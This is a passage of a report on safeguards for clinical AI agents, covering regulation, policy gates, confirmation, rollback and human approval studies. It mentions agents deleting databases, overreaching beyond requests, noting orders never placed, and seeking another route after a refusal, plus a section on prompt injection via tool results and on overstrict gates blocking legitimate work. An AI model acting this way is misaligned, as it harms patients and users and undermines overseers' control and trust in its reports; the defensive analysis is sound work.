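Evidence from clinical agents in actual use is scarce. *Clinical AI agents*, a November review by Ardic (2026), finds "relatively limited prospective evaluation in routine clinical practice" and describes the evidence as mostly technical tests, early demonstrations and conceptual work. Xu and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from 223 studies found in a search that ended in October 2025. Hospitals therefore have to rely mainly on simulations, such as those used in MIRA and PhysicianBench, to judge agents that can change a patient's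 record.

Part of the difficulty is that trials must be large to detect changes in the rate of rare errors. If 1 percent of patients suffer a serious medication error under ordinary care, and an agent would halve this to 0.5 percent, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need about as many to detect a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent. A month's pilot with a few dozen doctors can show whether they like an agent, but it is too small to show whether the agent is safer than the care it replaces.

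### What US and EU rules require

How US law treats a health-care agent depends largely on the agent's purpose, and much less on whether it can change a record. In 2016, Congress excluded administrative software, including appointment and billing software, from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore doesn't review an agent that only moves appointments, even though losing a cardiology appointment can harm a patient.

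Software that helps clinicians make decisions is also exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decisions, and that professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. It said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

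An agent that drafts a potassium order and shows the doctor the lab result and the hospital's threshold could plausibly qualify. An agent that places the order itself goes beyond supporting a decision, and one that advises patients directly has no professional to review its reasoning. A state pilot like Utah's doesn't change this, because a state can waive its own rules but not federal device law.

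In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent body must assess such software before it goes on sale. The AI Act adds duties for AI in these classes, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. But these duties won't apply before August 2027, so device law remains the main control in late 2026. A booking agent will usually fall outside both the device rules and these added duties, but since August 2026 the AI Act has required developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

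Neither US nor EU law sets a maximum failure rate for agents. A manufacturer whose product counts as a medical device must justify its own performance standard, and a clinic that buys a booking agent must decide how many lost appointments it will accept.

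## Safeguards and what tests show they achieve

A clinic can lose fewer appointments without waiting for a better model by adding safeguards, meaning software or people that catch the agent's errors before they do harm. In the recovery formula, *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, safeguards raise *r*, the share of errors that get repaired in time. The errors a safeguard can catch depend mostly on where it acts, as these invented examples show.

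| Where it acts | Safeguard | An error it stops | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Fixed filter for emergencies | The model offers free slots to a caller who reports chest pain | The caller describes the pain in words that the filter doesn't contain |
| At the call | Argument validation | The agent books a slot that doesn't exist | The agent books a real slot with the wrong doctor |
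| At the call | Least permission | A booking agent orders a drug | A booking agent cancels the wrong visit |
| At the call | Policy rules in code | The agent orders potassium before looking up kidney function | The agent breaks a policy that nobody turned into a rule |
| At the call | Confirmation by the patient | The agent picks a morning slot for someone who works mornings | The agent uses the wrong patient number, which the patient can't check |
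| After the call | Reading back the record | The agent announces a change that never happened | The record matches the request as the agent misunderstood it |
| After the call | Retry key | The agent repeats an order after a lost reply | Two separate runs each place the order |
| After the call | Rollback | A wrong entry stays in the chart | A nurse has already given the dose |
| Around the run | Step limit | The agent searches in circles | The agent makes its mistake on the second step |
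| Around the run | Escalation when unsure | The agent guesses between two patients with the same name | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Around the run | Logs | A fault recurs because nobody can trace it | The first patient comes to harm |
| Around the run | Staff approval | The agent drafts a dose that a doctor recognises as too high | A tired doctor approves the draft without reading it |

### Fixed filters and a clinic agent

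A filter in ordinary code can check a patient's message before the model receives it. If the message matches a pattern such as "chest pain", the software sends a prepared emergency reply without running the model.

CareConnect, a scheduling agent from the American University of Beirut, has filters of this kind in English and Arabic for emergencies and for requests for medical advice or a diagnosis. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which is built on GPT-4o. Its eight tools find free slots; book, move and cancel appointments; list a patient's appointments; list doctors; send confirmations; and look up clinic information. The agent's loop runs for at most ten cycles. Each slot identifier belongs to one doctor, so a booking fails if the agent combines one doctor's name with another's slot. The booking still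 succeeds if the agent picks the wrong doctor and one of that doctor's slots.

The researchers tested the agent on 680 synthetic scenarios, using a database of 30 invented patients and 60 invented doctors.

| Scenarios | Number | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bookings | 160 | 90.6% |
| Changes and cancellations | 130 | 88.5% |
| Questions about the clinic | 130 | 92.3% |
| Safety | 150 | 96.0% |
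| Edge cases | 110 | 90.9% |
| All | 680 | 91.8% |

The paper describes the filters as providing "deterministic safety guarantees", yet the agent mishandled six of the 150 safety scenarios. A deterministic filter treats the same message the same way every time, but it can be wrong every time. If a caller says that an elephant is sitting on her chest and no pattern covers that phrase, the filter will always miss it.

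Hasan and colleagues don't say what the six safety failures were. They report that the agent correctly handled emergencies, requests for advice and requests for a diagnosis, which would mean that all six failures involved the fourth kind of safety scenario, staying within the agent's permitted scope. But they give no counts for the four kinds, and their breakdown of all 56 failed scenarios has no category for safety. It lists 21 conflicts between a patient's requirements, 18 forgotten constraints, 11 misread dates and six rare cases such as malformed input. The 96 percent figure would count a missed heart attack the same as an off-topic answer. With only 150 cases, the result is also compatible with a failure rate of about 2 to 8 percent on similar scenarios.

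They also report that validation caught every wrong tool call, 179 out of 3,462, before it reached the database. This is hard to reconcile with the misread dates. If a patient says "next Friday" on a Thursday and the agent picks the wrong Friday, the date still passes validation.

The comparison with human receptionists is weaker still. Hasan and colleagues compare CareConnect's 91.8 percent success rate with a human rate of 85 percent, which they estimated from the web pages of companies that sell virtual receptionists. No receptionist attempted the 680 scenarios. The researchers also compare a three-minute phone call with 6.6 seconds of computing time, which excludes the time the patient spends typing or talking.

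The test doesn't measure how often the filters divert ordinary requests. A patient who writes "I had chest pain in March and need to move my follow-up" could get the emergency message instead of an appointment.

### Permissions and confirmation of write actions

Least permission means giving an agent only the tools and credentials its job requires, so that it can't misuse others. This would have prevented the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, recommend describing an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account. But a booking agent needs permission to cancel appointments, so least permission can't prevent it from canceling the wrong one.

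Errors in write actions cause most of the damage to final records, so Cuadron and colleagues designed SABER, a safeguard that checks only those actions. Before each one, a second model restates the proposed call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it, and SABER gives the agent a short reminder of the relevant rules. Throughout the conversation, SABER also summarises older messages and brings back only those relevant to the current request. Write actions made up 14 to 18 percent of steps, so the user has to confirm only about one step in six.

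They tested the parts separately with Qwen3-Thinking on their corrected version of τ-bench:

| Safeguard | Airline tasks completed | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder of the rules | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Confirmation by the user | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

On the airline tasks, the gain from using both parts together is almost exactly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they catch different errors. On the shop tasks, using both did slightly worse than using either alone. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may be saturated, but saturation would explain a plateau better than a fall. The three-point difference could also be noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising older messages, because all the settings included it.

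Better models gained less from the full system. GPT-5 improved by 3.1 points on the airline tasks and 1.6 on the shop tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 8.2 points on the airline tasks but dropped by 1.3 on the shop tasks.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the user and confirmed each action, following written instructions that described what the customer wanted. The results therefore show what confirmation can achieve with a user who is attentive and never gets tired or impatient. A human user, such as a patient on a bad phone line, may say yes to anything that sounds roughly right.

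### Turning written policy into code

Software can enforce rules instead of reminding a model of them. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model reads a policy document and drafts rules, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against them. For example, the airline policy that basic economy flights can't be changed becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool for any basic economy booking. The checking code, called the gate, takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the customer agreed.

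Automatic checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One faulty rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the lookup tools needed for authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

Other faults show up only in use. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule banned payment requests when a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through the gate, this rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. A hospital could replay its own records in the same way before switching a rule on.

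They then ran a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, on τ²-bench with and without the gate, and used a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations:

| | Write actions | Share that broke policy | Tasks completed in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Shop, no gate | 611 | 30.8% | 52.4% |
| Shop, gate | 582 | 6.9% | 50.2% |

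The starting rates depend on how one reads the policy. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting rates fall to 36.8 percent for the airline and 13.6 percent for the shop, but the gate still lowers both.

Most of the rise in completed airline tasks may come from stopping the agents from changing records rather than from helping them finish. An agent that did nothing would leave the right records in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, or 48 percent. With the gate, Gemma made a third as many write actions as without it and completed 47.6 percent of the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B went from 22.8 to 46.8 percent while making about one write action in every nine runs.

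The shop results are better evidence because the agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it. Of the 40 violations that remained there, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further and proved that their gate always follows its rules. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs of τ²-bench without the gate, and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the gate refused calls without explanation. When refusals identified the broken rule, success was 70.9 percent, not significantly different from the rate without the gate.

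The proof shows that the gate's decisions follow the rules, but not that the rules match the hospital's policy, so people still have to write or review the rules. A model judge that read the full airline, shop and telephone policies still flagged 6.5 percent of runs with the gate, compared with 9.7 percent of runs without it, though an audit found some of the flags were mistaken.

In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the conversation and checks each write action against the policy. A model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent. It can also make mistakes, and it is slower. Runs took 74 percent longer in a version that Yu and colleagues rebuilt.

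Some rules, such as a maximum dose, belong in the system that carries out the action, where they apply to every agent. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline's policy document contains two warnings that the booking system doesn't check its own cancellation rules.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

An agent may read an email or web page containing text that somebody planted to steer it. The model receives this text in the same form as the rest of its input and may follow it. Developers can train models to give such text less weight, or can mark it as untrusted in the input, but the tools still run whatever the model requests. A gate can limit the damage by checking, for instance, whether the user named the recipient of a payment or the name appeared only in a document.

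These limits can also block legitimate work. The table includes Progent, which Yu and colleagues tested against their own gate. In Progent, a model writes a new set of permissions for each task.

| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
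| Progent, banking | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only access in seven fields | 22.3%, 3.8% | 53.1%, 12.5% |

The banking test had only 16 ordinary tasks, so the 8.3-point drop in tasks completed with the first gate could be due to chance. In a workplace-messaging test, however, one extra check on the rules stopped the 15 attacks out of 105 that had still succeeded, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

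These restrictions make an agent much less useful when legitimate tasks depend on details that it finds by reading. An agent told to "pay the bill in this file" has to send money to an account that the user never named, which is also what an attacker wants. A clinic would have the same problem if its agent had to send a referral to the address in a discharge letter. Read-only access hardly reduced usefulness in Sankar and colleagues' telephone-company tasks, where ordinary work needed almost no write actions.

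A gate on tool calls cannot stop an agent from giving a harmful reply. In the medical part of Sankar and colleagues' test, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded 21 to 37 percent of the time. These included attacks that manipulated a diagnosis or made the agent ignore an allergy.

### Checking and undoing a change

After the agent moves a cardiology visit from 9 June to 16 June, the harness can search the calendar for both dates before the patient gets a confirmation. If the visit on the 9th is still there, either the rescheduling call failed or the agent made a second booking. A similar check would find the PhysicianBench referrals that agents described in their notes but never placed, provided the note lists its orders in a form that code can compare with the record. MedHarness includes checks of this kind, but they can't correct a misunderstanding. If the agent requested the wrong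 doctor, the check would still pass because the calendar would match the request.

A retry key, or idempotency key, is a label that the harness attaches to a request. When the reply to an order gets lost, the safest retry uses the same key as the original request, because an ordering system that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of creating a second order.

The blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests building the key from the run and the step number, which covers an immediate retry. But if an agent gives up, looks at something else and orders again three steps later, the new order will have a different key, and so will an order from a second copy of the conversation. A key built from the patient, the drug and the date would catch both duplicates, though it would also block a second dose that the doctor wants on the same day.

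Sankar and colleagues' gate records a single-use action as under way before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the gate blocks any retry, and someone has to find out what happened. For potassium, a short delay is usually safer than a double dose.

Rollback restores an earlier state of the record. It is most useful when someone finds a mistake before anyone has acted on it. Restoring a whole chart to its 9:00 state would also erase what a nurse entered at 9:10, so the software should reverse only the agent's change. A staged change avoids some of these problems by keeping the agent's work as a draft until a person or program commits it, like the potassium order that waits for a doctor's signature.

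### Stopping and handing over

A step limit stops a run that is making no progress, but it can also stop one that needs more time. CareConnect's 21 failures over conflicting requirements occurred when the agent couldn't negotiate an alternative within its turn limit. A clinic should therefore send these calls to a receptionist with the conversation attached, instead of ending them with an error.

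An agent can also hand over earlier, when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 models in simulated situations with risky tools and found that agents were safer if they could withdraw when they lacked confidence. This helps only when the agent has some doubt about an error. In the Princeton experiments, low confidence predicted failed runs poorly for most models, so a clinic can't rely on the agent to catch its own mistakes. Fixed triggers for a handover, such as two patients with the same name, don't depend on the agent's confidence.

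A clinic needs logs to tell how often its safeguards fail, though logs don't prevent a failure as it happens. Pan and colleagues want each log to link the version of the system to the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the final effect. A log that also counts successful runs gives the total number of runs, which public incident lists lack.

### What a reviewer can find

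A human reviewer can catch errors that no rule covers, such as a plausible but wrong explanation of why a patient's potassium keeps falling, but needs enough knowledge and time to do so. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) illustrate how hard that can be in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work with data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and took the correct answers from a published analysis of the same data. In 18 of the 27 runs, the agent had to carry out a statistical analysis and write it up.

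When the agent planned the analysis itself, all six runs in two of the three working modes left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the code mishandled cases exactly on a boundary. Nothing in the output showed the error. Repeating the run can reveal random errors, but here it would have given the same wrong number. When the researchers supplied a detailed plan, nearly all runs included the right eyes, but they kept adding a variable even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why.

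One of the 18 runs produced no output. Of the other 17 summaries, eight were satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two contained clinically meaningful errors. In one of those two, the agent reported that patients who started with better eyesight kept good eyesight for a shorter time. The true relationship was the opposite, but the agent confidently explained the apparent paradox.

Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert has to check the code line by line, a burden they call a "verification time-tax". They judge that a non-expert would miss these errors, though they didn't test any reviewers. That judgement is reasonable, because finding the errors required a comparison with the published analysis and its code, which a hospital asking a new question wouldn't have. The agent can do some of the checking itself. It almost never tested the assumptions behind its statistics unprompted, but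 it did so in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers explicitly told it to.

### How often people approve the wrong action

To measure what reviewers miss, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests in office tasks. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests. Many requests were unsafe only because of an earlier step. For example, in a clinic, "Send referral.pdf to Dr Lee?" looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent made the file from another patient's chart.

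| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

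More information clearly helped. The benefit of going from the log to the single statement is less certain, because the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. The statement also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software that produces it detected 89.2 percent of violations, so in real use it would fail to show the reviewer about one in nine.

Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Part of the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Better tools don't necessarily prevent this. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's log faster but also gave them false confidence.

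Showing people fewer approval prompts did not make them better at rejecting overreaching actions in the experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let 40.3 percent of those seven through. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

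Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show the reason. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a person can welcome a helpful action they didn't request.

### When approvals pile up

These participants made at most 18 decisions. Suppose a hospital's agent takes 27 steps for each of 40 patients, and a doctor has to confirm every write action. If one step in six is a write action, as in the airline and shop tasks, the doctor gets 180 requests. At 33 seconds each, answering them takes about an hour and 40 minutes.

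Few people reviewing a long series of requests would read the last as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this can make a stricter policy, which sends more actions for review, less safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. If a selective filter sends a reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer has time to read them and stops 90 percent of those eight, or about seven. If the reviewer gets all 1,000 and stops only half of the dangerous ones, five are stopped. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on how quickly attention declines, which a hospital would have to measure by adding known errors to the queue.

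There is some evidence that people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do; some cases had both problems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

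The case for human review is still strong where mistakes are severe and requests are few. A doctor who signs five opioid orders a day can check each one against the chart, and knows things about the patient that the agent doesn't. Reviewing every appointment and refill this closely isn't possible, so software should check the actions it can check reliably. That leaves the doctor more attention for the orders that need judgement.

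### What it costs to refuse

A stricter safeguard usually refuses more good requests, and good requests are far more common in real work than they were in Hossain and colleagues' test. If 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did there, the results would be roughly these:

| | Short description | Statement of the overall consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
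| Legitimate requests refused | 83 | 140 |
| Reviewing time | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |

People would probably refuse less often if nearly every request were harmless, but they would probably also miss more of the unsafe ones. On these figures, stopping three more unsafe requests takes almost five more hours of reviewing and results in 57 or 58 more wrong refusals.

A refusal can hold up a patient's care, because someone has to notice it and do the work another way. Agents seldom do this themselves. In Sankar and colleagues' test, agents later completed only 48 of 526 refused actions, even when the gate explained the refusal, though many of the refused actions should never have gone ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes the opposite problem, in which an agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to get the same result. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but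 not if the user wanted the agent to stop.

Delaying 58 orders and spending five hours is well worth it if the three unsafe requests are tenfold overdoses. But if they are appointments at the wrong time of day, most clinics would do better to let them through and make the appointments easy to change.
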